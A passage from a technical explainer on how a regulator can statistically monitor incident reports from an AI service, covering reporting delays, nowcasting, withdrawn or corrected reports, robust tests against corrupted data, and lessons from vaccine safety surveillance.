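|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.12 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 21% | 0.43 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 30% | 0.89 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 37% | 1.47 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 43% | 2.15 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 63% | 6.33 | 19 | 14 |

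With prompt reports, the bet on a doubled rate has a 39% chance of detecting a doubling within ten weeks. With delayed reports, the chance is 10% for the corrected version and less than 1% for the uncorrected one. If reports arrive at their average pace, the corrected score takes about 23 weeks to reach 20 and the uncorrected score about 44. The correction therefore recovers most of the time lost, but not all of it, because it cannot replace information that has not arrived. It is also much faster than waiting for each week's count to be nearly complete.

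Scaling up the number of reports while leaving the expected count at 5 overstates the evidence. Four reports at 43% completeness suggest 9.3 incidents, but the regulator has only four independent pieces of evidence, and using 2^9.3 counts them as more than nine. At the limit rate, a score calculated this way averages 38 in week ten instead of 1. *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records* (Leite, 2018) reduces the expected count instead, because scaling up the observed count "would artificially inflate power".

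Claims of safety need the same correction. With no reports by week ten, the upper limit of 4.7 applies to the expected number of reports. Dividing by 43% gives an upper limit of 11 expected incidents, or 1.1 a week, which is more than twice the limit of 0.5. The regulator would need 16 and a half weeks without a report, instead of nine and a half, to say that the rate is below 0.5.

### When reporting speeds up

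A corrected alarm is valid only if reports do not arrive faster than the regulator assumes, whereas an uncorrected alarm is valid for any delays. Suppose the companies switch to an online form at the end of week ten, which clears the whole backlog and makes reporting immediate from then on. The regulator doesn't know this and still expects 2.15 reports. If the service runs exactly at its limit, the score then averages 17.4 instead of 1. The regulator will raise an alarm if it has eight or more reports, and at the limit rate there is a 13% chance of that many incidents in ten weeks.

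The size of the error follows from a simple formula. At the limit rate, the average score on a given date is

e^(Λ_true − Λ_assumed),

where Λ_true is the expected number of reports given the real delays and Λ_assumed is the number that the regulator uses. In the example, the exponent is 5 − 2.15 = 2.85. A smaller change does less damage. If the average delay is four weeks instead of eight throughout the ten weeks, the score averages 2.8. If it is 16 weeks, the score averages 0.42, so alarms become rarer and the regulator loses power but not protection.

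Franks, Sandhu and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness properties of a sequential test for vaccine safety*, found the same pattern when they simulated a test that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for flu vaccines. The test gave more false signals when the assumed delays were longer than the real ones, and fewer when they were shorter. They also found that errors in the assumed delay mattered little compared with a real increase in risk, and mainly changed how long the test took to signal. That is reassuring for insurance claims, whose delays seldom change drastically from one year to the next, but less so where a new reporting system or legal deadline can release months of reports at once.

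A correct average delay is not enough if many reports share the same delay. Suppose one company files all the reports, and by week ten it has filed either 86% of them or none, with equal probability. On average, 43% have arrived, just as the regulator assumes. But the score averages 8.6 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, or 4.3 overall. This problem arises when the filing schedule is unpredictable, but not when it is known, because the regulator can then build it into F.

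### Fast for alarms, slow for safety

A regulator that does not know the exact reporting delays should assume the fastest plausible reporting when raising an alarm and the slowest plausible reporting when claiming safety.

The rule for alarms rests on the same comparison as before. If each report had arrived at the fastest plausible speed, the regulator would always have had at least as many reports as it really has. The score for that imaginary count is a valid e-process, and the real score is never higher. "Fastest" means that the assumed share F(u) is at least as high as the true share at every delay u. If two scenarios cross, for instance because one has more reports in the first week and the other has more by the tenth, the regulator can use the higher share at each delay. Ignoring delay is the extreme version of the rule, which treats all reports as immediate.

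Suppose the regulator is confident that delays are exponential with an average of between four and twelve weeks. By week ten, it expects 3.16 reports if the average is four weeks and 1.61 if it is twelve. It raises an alarm at nine reports, and it needs 19 weeks without a report to declare the service below its limit. If it knew that the average was eight weeks, it would need eight reports and 16.5 weeks, respectively. If it ignored the delay, it would raise an alarm at twelve reports.

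However wide the range of possible delays, an alarm never needs more reports than it would with no correction for delay. The correction needed for a claim of safety has no upper limit, because reporting can always be slower than anyone thought. Delays for AI incidents range from days to months, so assuming slow reporting may rule out any claim of safety about recent weeks.

### Nowcasting

Regulators usually want to know how many incidents have happened as well as whether to raise an alarm. Estimating that number from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) explain in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* that it differs from forecasting because the events have already happened. Insurers have long made such estimates for claims that are "incurred but not reported", since they must hold enough money to pay them.

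The data for a nowcast form a reporting triangle, with a row for each period in which events happened and a column for each delay. The most recent rows are the shortest. The following made-up example, for a busier service, shows the total number of reports received for each month's incidents.

| Month of incident | By the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Estimated total |
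|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| February | 8 | 12 | 16 | | 20 |
| March | 6 | 9 | | | 15 |
| April | 10 | | | | 25 |

The chain ladder method, probably the most common in insurance, fills the gaps with growth factors. The totals for January to March grew from 18 in the first column to 27 in the second, a factor of 1.5. The next factor is 24/18, or 1.33, and the last is 10/8, or 1.25. The estimate for April, which has ten reports so far, is therefore 10 × 1.5 × 1.33 × 1.25 = 25 incidents. The regulator has 45 reports in all and estimates that 70 incidents have happened.

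The method assumes that every report arrives within three months and that delays follow the same pattern each month. Its last factor also uses data from January alone, whose total rose from eight to ten when two late reports arrived. With one late report instead of two, April's estimate would be 22.5.

Verbelen and colleagues use a more flexible method, which estimates the event rate and the delays together. It fills in the missing part of the triangle using an initial guess at both, re-estimates them from the completed triangle, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. This lets the method account for weekends and holidays, when offices process few reports. Wilsens and colleagues use machine-learning models in the estimation step to handle many such influences at once.

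A nowcast is useful for planning, but it should not be used as a count in an e-process. Scaling four reports up to 9.3 incidents was a simple nowcast, and using it as a count produced a score that averaged 38.

### Right truncation

Nowcasts and corrected e-processes both need an estimate of the delay distribution. Averaging the delays of the reports received so far underestimates the mean delay, because incidents with long delays are not in the data yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

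In the ten-week example, the true average delay is eight weeks, but the reports received by the end of week ten have an average delay of 2.7 weeks. None of them can have taken more than ten weeks, and an incident from week nine is included only if someone reported it almost at once. A regulator that took 2.7 weeks as the true average would believe it had 74% of the reports instead of 43%. Its alarms would still be valid, because it would be assuming that reports arrive faster than they do. But from four reports, it would estimate 5.4 incidents instead of 9.3, and it would declare services safe too early.

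Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, distinguish right truncation from right censoring. With censoring, the analyst might know that a patient was infected in March and had no symptoms by June, so the delay is at least three months. With truncation, the patient is missing from the data because nobody learns of the infection until symptoms appear. Incident monitoring almost always involves truncation, since the report is usually the first sign of the incident.

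The usual correction compares each delay only with delays short enough to have been observed by now. If an incident happened six weeks ago and its report took two weeks, the analyst divides the probability of a two-week delay by the probability of any delay up to six weeks. The analyst multiplies these ratios over all reports to get a likelihood, then chooses the delay distribution that maximizes it.

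The bias is stronger when incidents are becoming more frequent, because a larger share of them are recent. Charniga and colleagues report that even the method they recommend estimated the average poorly in simulations with very rapid growth and long delays. This is awkward for a regulator, who most needs the estimate when incidents are rising.

No correction can show how many reports have delays longer than the record. Suppose the record covers ten weeks and the true incident rate is twice what the regulator thinks, but the probability of each delay of up to ten weeks is half what it thinks. The remaining reports arrive later. The regulator would see the same pattern of reports in those ten weeks, because the number of reports depends only on the rate multiplied by the probability of each delay. It could estimate the rate by assuming a shape for the delay distribution, such as exponential,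 but it could barely test that assumption with the data.

Shikuri and Fujisawa therefore estimate delays from an older group with a long follow-up and apply part of the result to the new group. This works only if the relevant part of the process is the same in both groups. For a new product, the closest older group may be a different product with different users and a different reporting system.

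### How an estimated delay weakens the guarantee

The 5% guarantee assumes that the delay distribution is known. In practice, the regulator estimates it and uses the estimate in the formula for Λ_R without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty.

Suppose the regulator followed 20 old incidents until all their reports had arrived, and found an average delay of eight weeks. If delays are exponential, a 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 5.4 to 13.1 weeks. If the true average is 5.4 weeks, the score in week ten averages 1.8 at the limit rate instead of 1, and the line at 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

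The regulator can restore the guarantee by setting aside part of the 5% for this uncertainty. From the 20 old incidents, it calculates a lower bound for the average delay that is wrong at most 1% of the time. Here, the bound is 5.0 weeks. The regulator then assumes that the average delay equals this bound and raises the alarm line from 20 to 25, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 4% if the bound is correct. The two probabilities add up to at most 5%. In week ten, the regulator needs nine reports for an alarm, only one more than if it knew the delay distribution exactly.

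This accounts for sampling error but not for changes in how quickly reports arrive. The 20 old incidents show how long reports took in the past, and the guarantee holds only if reporting has not become faster since. The regulator can update its estimate as new reports arrive, as long as it applies each update only to future reports. If it used the reports it is testing to recalculate the expected counts for past weeks, it would be changing its bets after seeing the outcome.

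### Delay corrections in vaccine monitoring

Vaccine researchers introduced such corrections because flu campaigns are short. *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes the method that the Vaccine Safety Datalink used for the pandemic and seasonal flu vaccines of 2009–10. The method reduced the expected number of cases in two steps. The first allowed for the time at risk, since someone vaccinated last week has lived through only one week of a six-week risk period. The second allowed for the share of hospital records that had probably arrived. As Leite explains, if past rates imply ten cases and half the records have arrived, the test uses five.

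Greene and colleagues used a different rule for a second design, which compares each person's risk period with another period in the same person's life. They counted an event only if the corresponding week had already passed in both periods. Otherwise, cases would have had less time to accumulate in the later period, and the comparison would have been unfair.

Leite adapted the first method to British general practice records, in which about three-quarters of the relevant diagnoses appeared within a month. Her trial system found no signal for Guillain–Barré syndrome after flu vaccination in two seasons. It had at least 80% power only to detect a fourfold or larger increase in risk. Removing the delays did not increase the power much, so the main problem was that the disease is rare. A regulator who expects only five incidents in ten weeks has the same problem.

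The Food and Drug Administration has monitored the flu vaccine since 2008 with the Updating Sequential Probability Ratio Test. Thomas MaCurdy and colleagues set out the test in an unpublished 2009 working paper, and Franks and colleagues describe it as the first method in drug and vaccine safety to account for late data. The method uses the delays of previous years to calculate how many cases should be visible at each test and sets its alarm threshold accordingly, so it assumes that this year's delays are the same.

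Burwen, Sandhu and colleagues (2012), in *Surveillance for Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination among the Medicare population, 2009-2010*, report on the season of the swine flu pandemic. Medicare is the US public health insurance program mainly for older people. Its weekly claims included 14.0 million seasonal and 3.3 million pandemic vaccinations by the end of July 2010. They based the expected rate on the five previous years and adjusted it for late claims, which lowered the alarm threshold in the early weeks. The observed rate stayed below the threshold at all 26 tests. With an unadjusted threshold, the early tests would also have raised no alarm, but they would have provided much less evidence about whether the vaccine was safe.

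For the next four seasons, the agency spread its 5% false-alarm probability equally over 26 tests, or about 0.19% each. According to *Near real-time surveillance for Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination* (2017), twenty were weekly, five were held in reserve for unplanned checks, and one came at the end of the season. The reserve gives some of an e-process's freedom to make unplanned checks, but the agency has to set their number in advance.

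In the Korean study of COVID-19 vaccines, Jeong and colleagues adjusted the expected number of cases for late claims. They multiplied the time that vaccinated people spent at risk by the background rate, then by the share of that month's cases that should have entered the database by the date of the test. They treated a month as complete once 95% of its claims were in. They had delay data for 2019 and for February to June 2020, when claims came in faster. They used the faster period "to minimize false signal detection", since assuming faster reporting raises the expected count and makes a false alarm less likely.

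They also used the lower of the 2018 and 2019 background rates to make the test more sensitive. For myocarditis at ages 18 to 39, that meant 1.93 cases per 100,000 person-years instead of 2.75, which reduced the expected count by 30%. The cautious assumption about delays therefore did not make the test as a whole cautious, though the test allowed a margin before counting a risk as raised.

An error in the assumed delays matters less when the signal is strong. The first signal for myocarditis at ages 18 to 39, in September 2021, was based on 11 cases after a first dose of mRNA vaccine, when about 1.6 were expected. If 20% more of the claims had arrived than Jeong and colleagues assumed, the expected count would have been 1.9, and the excess would still have been clear. At ages 40 to 64, there were 47 cases against about 22 expected, and the log likelihood ratio was 2.40. The published figures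 imply that this was a test for a risk above 1.5 times the background rate. With the same 20% error, the log likelihood ratio would have dropped to about 0.5, too low for a signal even in a single test at the 5% level. An error of that size is most likely early in a campaign, when most doses are recent.

The study also monitored colonic diverticulitis, a bowel disease that the vaccines are not thought to cause, and found no signal for it in any group. A large error in the assumed delays would probably have produced one, but the test allows a margin, so this check could easily have missed a moderate error. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that past averages may not match the real delays during the campaign, and recommend updating the averages every month. They also suggest collecting records directly from a sample of hospitals, because insurance claims can take three to six months or longer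 to become available.

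## Reports that are withdrawn or corrected

Reporting delay can only add reports to a past week. A revision can also remove a report because the event never met the definition, merge two reports of the same incident, move an incident to another date, or reclassify it as more or less serious. When reports are only late, alarms based on uncorrected counts are safe because the reports never outnumber the real incidents, but that argument fails once some reports are false.

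In the running example, twelve reports in ten weeks give the bet on a doubled rate a score of 27.6, and the regulator raises an alarm. If a company then withdraws one report, the score drops to 13.8, below the line at 20. If companies withdraw four reports, it drops to 1.7. Merging two reports into one has the same effect as withdrawing one. Changing an incident's date doesn't affect this bet as long as the incident stays within the ten weeks, but it can change a CUSUM substantially. In the earlier ten-week table, the CUSUM ended at 21.0. Moving one incident from week nine to week three would have halved that to 10.5, even though the total number of incidents stayed the same.

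### Was the alarm false?

Whether the alarm was false depends on the service's true incident rate, so withdrawn reports do not settle the question. Four reports about a dangerous service can be mistaken, and twelve real incidents can occur at a safe service in ten weeks by chance. The regulator has to distinguish how often its procedure raises false alarms from how strong the current evidence is.

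The procedure's error rate depends on whether its assumptions hold, not on how a single alarm turns out. Suppose a service runs exactly at its limit and false reports add another 0.1 a week, so that one report in six is false. The score then averages e^F instead of 1, where F is the expected number of false reports so far. After ten weeks, that average is 2.7. The chance of ever raising a false alarm increases from about 4% to 19%. If more than about 31% of reports are false, a service at its limit is certain to set off the alarm eventually.

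The eight remaining reports give a score of 1.7, which is now the current evidence. If 10% of such services run at double the limit, as assumed earlier, the probability that this one does drops from 75% to 16%. A regulator that restricted the service in week ten now has good reason to reconsider. It should still keep the alarm in its records, because it needs a complete list of alarms to judge its procedure. An adjuster would not preserve the earlier evidence, because it protects against a score that falls as new weeks come in and assumes that the highest score came from correct data.

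The score of 1.7 may be too low, because after an alarm the company has a strong incentive to contest each report, while perhaps nobody looks for unreported incidents. Checking only the reports that were filed cannot cause a false alarm, but it can make a dangerous service look safe.

### Choosing among snapshots

A regulator might recalculate the score on every new snapshot (the dataset as it stood on a given date) and raise an alarm if any version reaches 20. This amounts to picking the snapshot with the highest score, which weakens the guarantee even if each snapshot is fair on its own.

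Suppose a service at its limit averages four clear-cut incidents in ten weeks, and each monthly snapshot of that same ten-week period also includes an average of one borderline report. In an extreme case, staff reclassify the borderline reports from scratch every month. Each snapshot then contains five reports on average, and its score averages 1. A snapshot chosen in advance has a 0.5% chance of containing twelve or more reports. But the highest score among twelve snapshots averages 3.4, and the chance that at least one of them contains twelve or more reports is 2.6%.

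*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) analyzes the same kind of selection on leaderboards, which rank AI models by performance. A developer may privately test V variants of a model and publish only the best. Khosravi and Huo prove that raising the alarm line from 1/α to V/α restores the guarantee, and that a much lower line fails for some ways of choosing the variant. For twelve snapshots, the line would be 240 instead of 20, and the regulator would need 16 reports in week ten instead of 12. The regulator would also have to fix the number of snapshots beforehand.

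A simpler option is to choose one snapshot in advance, such as the one taken 60 days after each week ends. This only helps if most corrections arrive before the snapshot. The Michigan company that reported a faulty shutter on its kiln gauge retracted the report after 129 days, so a 60-day snapshot would have missed the retraction.

### Four repairs

The safest fix is to count only incidents that investigators have confirmed. If they never confirm a false report, the confirmed count cannot exceed the number of real incidents, so the original threshold of 20 remains valid. However, confirmation takes time, and the guarantee fails if investigators later overturn their own decisions.

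Another option is to define the null hypothesis in terms of reports as first published. The regulator might rule that a service may generate at most 0.6 published reports a week. Since a later withdrawal does not change what companies first published, the data are final at once. But an alarm then means only that reports are too frequent, so a wave of mistaken complaints would set off a correct alarm even if nobody had come to harm.

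To test the rate of real incidents with unconfirmed reports, the regulator can add an allowance for false ones to the expected count:

2^R · e^(−(Λ + F)),

where R is the number of reports and F is the highest plausible expected number of false ones. With 0.1 false reports a week, F is 1 in week ten, and the alarm needs 13 reports instead of 12. The calculation is the same as for a limit of 0.6 published reports, but the conclusion is about real incidents, so it requires evidence that false reports are no more frequent than assumed.

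It also requires false reports to be independent. Suppose they come in a burst of five every 50 weeks, perhaps because a news story prompts several people to report the same misunderstanding. False reports still average 0.1 a week, but at the limit rate the score in week ten averages 181 instead of 1.

A fourth repair works for bursts too. Each false report can at most double the score, so the regulator divides the score by 2 for every false report it wants to tolerate. If no more than b reports are false, then

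2^(R − b) · e^(−Λ) ≤ 2^N · e^(−Λ),

where N is the number of real incidents. The line at 20 therefore remains valid, as it did for uncorrected late reports. It does not matter when the false reports arrive or who files them.

The next table compares the rules. The detection times assume that the rate of real incidents has doubled and that reports arrive at an even pace. For the two rules based on 0.6 reports a week, they also assume 0.1 false reports a week.

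| Rule | Main assumption | Alarm in week ten | Weeks to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | No report is false | 12 reports | 16 |
| Count confirmed incidents, with a four-week wait | Confirmations are final | 9 confirmed incidents from weeks 1–6 | 20 |
| Limit published reports to 0.6 a week | The limit applies to reports, true or false | 13 reports | 18 |
| Allow for 0.1 false reports a week | False reports are independent and no more frequent than that | 13 reports | 18 |
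| Tolerate four false reports | No more than four reports are false | 16 reports | 30 |

The regulator need not choose b beforehand. Khosravi and Huo instead calculate and publish, with each claim, the number of corrupted records it can withstand. In the incident count, 15 reports in week ten would give a score of 221. Halving this three times leaves 27.6, and a fourth halving would take it below 20. The regulator could therefore announce that the service is above its limit unless more than three of the 15 reports are false. With a probability of at least 95%, every such statement it ever makes is correct. The alarm at twelve reports could not withstand a single withdrawal, and the regulator could have said so at the time.

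In a comparison of two groups, Khosravi and Huo distinguish forged records from altered ones. In the earlier logrank example, an incident multiplied the score by 1.6 under the new version and by 0.8 under the old. A forged incident can therefore inflate the score by a factor of 1.6, but altering a real incident's record to move it from the old version to the new inflates the score by a factor of 1.6/0.8 = 2. When bets are small, an altered record can raise the logarithm of the score by about twice as much as a forged one.

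They tested the method on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous AI models. Of the four pairs of models shown, the rankings of the clearly separated pairs could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, and the ranking of the closest pair about 200. A monitor with a dozen reports can lose much less evidence than these pairs, which had thousands of votes.

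### When a share of the data is corrupt

Older robust methods assume a limit on the share of bad data instead of the number of bad records. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), this approach began in 1965 with Peter Huber, who capped the factor that any one observation can contribute to a likelihood ratio. Saha and Ramdas (2024) turn his idea into an anytime-valid test in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*.

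Let L be the usual weekly payoff and ε the share of weeks that may be corrupt. The test first replaces L by a capped version that stays between a lower bound c′ and an upper bound c″. It then divides by the largest average that this capped payoff could have under the null hypothesis:

capped L / [average of capped L at the limit + (c″ − c′) · ε].

The second term in the denominator allows for the worst case, in which corruption turns the lowest payoff into the highest in a share ε of weeks. The result averages at most 1, so the threshold of 20 applies to the product over all weeks. As ε approaches zero, the caps disappear and the method becomes the ordinary bet.

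For the regulator's bet on a doubled rate, the payoffs are as follows.

| Reports in the week | Ordinary bet | Up to 1% of weeks corrupt | Up to 5% of weeks corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 621 | 3.27 | 1.83 |
| Weeks to detect a doubled rate in clean data | 16 | 20 | 35 |

Ten mistaken reports in one week would be enough to raise an alarm with the ordinary bet, but with a cap they count no more than three reports would. The cap also applies to real incidents, so the test responds slowly to a sudden disaster. Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, a measure of how much their distributions differ. Beyond that limit, a safe service with corrupt data could look exactly like a dangerous one. For weekly counts with means of 0.5 and 1, the limit is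 about 12%.

The method lets an adversary adapt to earlier data, but the distribution of each new observation must stay within ε of one that the null hypothesis allows. A cluster of bad weeks can violate this condition. If a faulty form produces false reports in week six and will certainly do so again in week seven, the chance of corruption in week seven is 100%, even if ε is set at 1%. Khosravi and Huo simulated 5,000 votes between equally good models and added a burst of 20 forged votes. The robust test with a fixed share gave a false result 27% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary betting. With 40 or more forged votes, both gave a false result every time. The method that divides by a factor for each forged vote gave one less than 5% of the time. The fixed-share test was also valid when the forged votes arrived at random times.

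*Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) constructs intervals for an average under a similar limit on corruption. This method too requires knowing the limit in advance, along with a bound on how widely the uncorrupted data vary.

### Robust alpha spending

Silva and Maro deal with revised data in the tests that vaccine monitors already use. Many studies freeze each dataset after its first analysis, even if someone later finds errors, to satisfy the anchoring assumption that earlier data never change. Others restart testing at the full 5% significance level, as if they had not tested before. Silva and Maro consider neither solution satisfactory.

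They illustrate the problem with a study that compares a risk period, the 28 days after vaccination, with the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk period. The study has two tests and allows a false-alarm probability of up to 2.5% for the first. With four events at that point, the test signals only if all four fall in the risk period, which has a probability of 1.2% if the vaccine is harmless. If the test signals and a correction then moves one event to the later period, only three of the four remain in the risk period. Signalling on three out of four would have required a false-alarm probability of 11.1%, more than twice the allowance for the whole study.

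Robust alpha spending sets an error margin in advance. In a comparison of two groups, the user specifies the largest cumulative number of events that may turn out to be unreal, missed, or assigned to the wrong group. In a Poisson count, only unreal events need a margin, because the user can add missed events to the next test without increasing the false-alarm probability. The method then sets thresholds that keep false alarms within the planned spending even if the data contain the specified maximum number of errors. It also extends the study to preserve the chance of detecting a real effect.

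For Poisson counts, this raises each threshold by the size of the margin. The regulator's earlier two-look plan raised an alarm at seven incidents by week five or ten by week ten. A margin of one raises these thresholds to eight and eleven. If all reports are real, the chance of detecting a doubled rate within ten weeks falls from 56% to 43%. Dividing an e-process by 2 for each tolerated report raises its thresholds in the same way, but an e-process has no planned end for the regulator to postpone.

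Silva and Maro simulated each design 1,000 times, with a target of 90% power to detect a doubled risk. The table gives the false-alarm probabilities for Poisson counts. Its last row shows how long a signal takes when the risk is doubled and no report is false.

| False reports in the data | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
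| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Average number of events before a signal | 16.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 |

When the margin matches the actual number of false reports, the false-alarm probability is close to 5%. One cell is slightly above 5%, but the excess is within the simulation's random error of about 0.7 percentage points. Three unforeseen false reports more than triple the false-alarm probability. Each step up in the margin adds about two and a half events to the wait.

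Other designs show the same pattern. In a comparison of two equally large groups, three misassigned events raised the false-alarm probability to 18.2% without a margin and 4.1% with a margin of three. The average wait grew from 53 to 78 events. When the baseline was estimated from 50 past events, the corresponding false-alarm probabilities were 17.9% and 4.6%. Power stayed above 90% in every scenario.

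Silva and Maro also applied the method to real data from nine sites, extracted twice several months apart, on a medical product with a known side effect. The first extract contained 16 events in the treatment group and four in the comparison group, but one of those four was missing from the second extract. The first test gave a signal because the ordinary threshold was 16. A margin of one raised the threshold to 17, so there was no signal. Since the risk was real, the margin only delayed a correct result. The margin would have been useful if the missing event had been in the treatment group.

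They conclude from a simulated study of 120 events, about 10% of them misclassified, that a margin of two appears sufficient at that error rate. The support is weak because the study was a single run in which the errors largely canceled out, with five events wrongly counted as exposed to the product and four as unexposed by the end. False reports do not cancel out in a simple incident count. If 10% are false, the regulator can expect about one false report among 12 and ten among 100. A fixed margin therefore suits a short study, but long-term monitoring needs an allowance that grows with time.

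### How much public-health data change

Records from the COVID-19 pandemic show how large revisions can be, though they mix withdrawals with late reports. In *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found that indicators from medical insurance claims had a median error of over 10% when first published and took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. These changes were fairly regular, but official counts of cases and deaths changed more erratically, as audits and cleared backlogs added or removed thousands at once. On July 16, 2020, for example, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that technical problems had delayed over the previous two weeks.

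A small net change can hide larger corrections. According to *Should we remain hopeful?*, Wuhan added 542 missed cases to its total in April 2020 and removed 217, mainly duplicates from patients treated in more than one hospital or district. The total rose by only 0.6%, from 50,008 to 50,333, although the city had corrected 759 entries. *Modeling the change in European and US COVID-19 death rates* reports that China also added 1,290 deaths that month, which raised its recorded case mortality by 50%. It also describes legitimate downward revisions, since many authorities at first counted every infected person who died as a COVID-19 death.

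A withdrawal is visible when it makes the running total of cases fall from one day to the next, so that the day's count of new cases is negative. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* found negative values in 0.77% of daily case counts for US counties and 0.05% of those for states between March and June 2020. Yet *Clinical, social, and policy factors in COVID-19 cases and deaths* found at least one negative count in about 66% of counties. These figures understate how often agencies removed cases, because a removal is hidden on any day when at least as many new cases are added.

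### Predicting revisions with Delphi-RF

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which built the repository, also developed Delphi-RF, a method for predicting how a count will change. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It learns from past counts that have had time to settle, usually those of the previous 180 or 365 days. Its inputs include the current weekly average, the day of the week and the size of recent revisions. It produces a range of likely final values. For the daily COVID-19 data, the final value is the count after a fixed wait of 14 to 60 days.

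Delphi-RF helps most in the first few days. For Massachusetts COVID-19 cases, the first published figures differed from the later ones by a factor of about 13, and the method reduced the typical error to roughly 13%. For counts of COVID-19-related insurance claims, its error was about 26% on the first day and 13% after two weeks, when the error in the uncorrected figures was roughly 20%. These results are for a 180-day training period. On daily COVID-19 data, Delphi-RF was about as accurate as Epinowcast, an established Bayesian method, and far faster.

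The method became less accurate during the Omicron wave, when the pattern of revisions changed abruptly and the training data were already out of date. Its relative errors were also larger when counts were very low. Both weaknesses matter for serious incidents, which are rare and may prompt a change in reporting. Tang and colleagues say that most revisions in their data came from delay and very few from corrected errors. Good results on such data are therefore little evidence that anyone can predict withdrawals.

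### Keeping dated snapshots

If a database stores only the current version of each report, nobody can check an old alarm. In the running example, an auditor who opened the database after four withdrawals would find eight reports and a score of 1.7, and might conclude that the regulator had made a mistake. With the snapshot from week ten, the auditor could recalculate the score of 27.6 from the twelve reports and confirm that the regulator had followed its rule.

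The Delphi repository makes such checks possible because it stores with every value both the date of the events and the date the value was issued. Users can retrieve the data as they stood on any date to learn "what was known when", as Reinhart and colleagues put it. Many of the original sources keep no accessible history, so the Delphi group tracks their revisions itself. A regulator that depends on someone else's incident database can do the same by saving a copy every week. It should also store that week's expected count and bet, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the regulator chose them before seeing the data.

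The archive needs an identifier for each report, along with the date and reason for every change, because saved totals don't show which reports changed. If the total falls from twelve to eight, companies may have withdrawn four reports, or withdrawn six and filed two new ones. *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* notes that when a source publishes only its running total, a correction is counted on the day it is made rather than the day of the tests. Researchers have handled the resulting negative counts in incompatible ways. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* dropped them, while *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* subtracted them from the previous day. A monitor that dropped them would keep withdrawn reports in its score permanently.

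Snapshots also let a regulator test a monitor fairly before relying on it, by replaying past years week by week to see when its alarm would have gone off. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* warns that results from finalized data "will not deliver an honest answer" about usefulness in real time. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* asks researchers to state how much their data change after publication.

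The regulator can get the numbers it needs for these repairs from the same archive. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same test dataset at every update and measuring how it changes. Suppose the regulator finds that companies withdrew ten of the reports they had filed over 100 weeks, or 0.1 a week. As with uncertain delays, it can set aside 1% of its 5% for the error in this estimate. The upper bound is then 0.2 false reports a week and the alarm line rises to 25, so the regulator needs 15 reports in week ten for an alarm. It should base the estimate on reports old enough that most withdrawals have already happened, because companies have had less time to withdraw recent ones.

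## Changes in what must be reported

Even if every report is prompt and final, widening the reporting rule can make a safe service look dangerous, and narrowing it can hide a real increase in harm.

### Severity and the captured share

Suppose each incident has a severity, from a bruise to a death, and companies must report every incident at or above a threshold. Write λ(t) for the rate of incidents of any severity and p(t) for the captured share, which is the proportion that reach the threshold. The reported rate is then

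λ_R(t) = λ(t) · p(t).

If each incident's severity is independent of the timing and severity of the others, the reported incidents again form a Poisson process. The regulator can keep its e-process if it calculates the expected count from λ_R.

Suppose the limit of 0.5 incidents a week dates from a time when the rule captured 40% of all incidents, and a wider definition now captures 60%. A service exactly at its limit causes as much harm as before, but its reported rate rises by half, to 0.75 a week. In ten weeks it produces 7.5 reports on average, while the regulator still expects 5. The bet on a doubled rate then averages

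e^(7.5 − 5) = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2

instead of 1. The chance of a false alarm within the ten weeks rises from 1.6% to about 13%. If monitoring continues, a false alarm is certain, because 1.5 times the limit is above the 1.44 at which the regulator's capital tends to grow.

Suppose a narrower definition lowers the captured share from 60% to 40%, and the regulator overlooks the change. If the rate of harm then doubles, the reported rate reaches only 1.33 times the limit. That is below 1.44, so the capital tends to shrink and the regulator may never notice the doubling.

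### Announced, silent and retroactive changes

A regulator that knows of a change in advance can rescale the expected count. If the wider definition takes effect after week five and multiplies reports by 1.5, the expected count by week ten is 2.5 + 3.75 = 6.25, and an alarm needs 14 reports instead of 12. The martingale argument still holds because the regulator fixes each week's bet and expected count before the week begins. The guarantee holds whatever the reason for the change, even if the regulator widens the definition because of a bad month, as long as the new definition applies only to later weeks and their expected counts change with it.

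Other changes happen without an announcement, for instance when companies get better at detecting incidents or publicity prompts more people to complain. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' reports. If a software update adds this feature, reports will rise even if the cars crash no more often.

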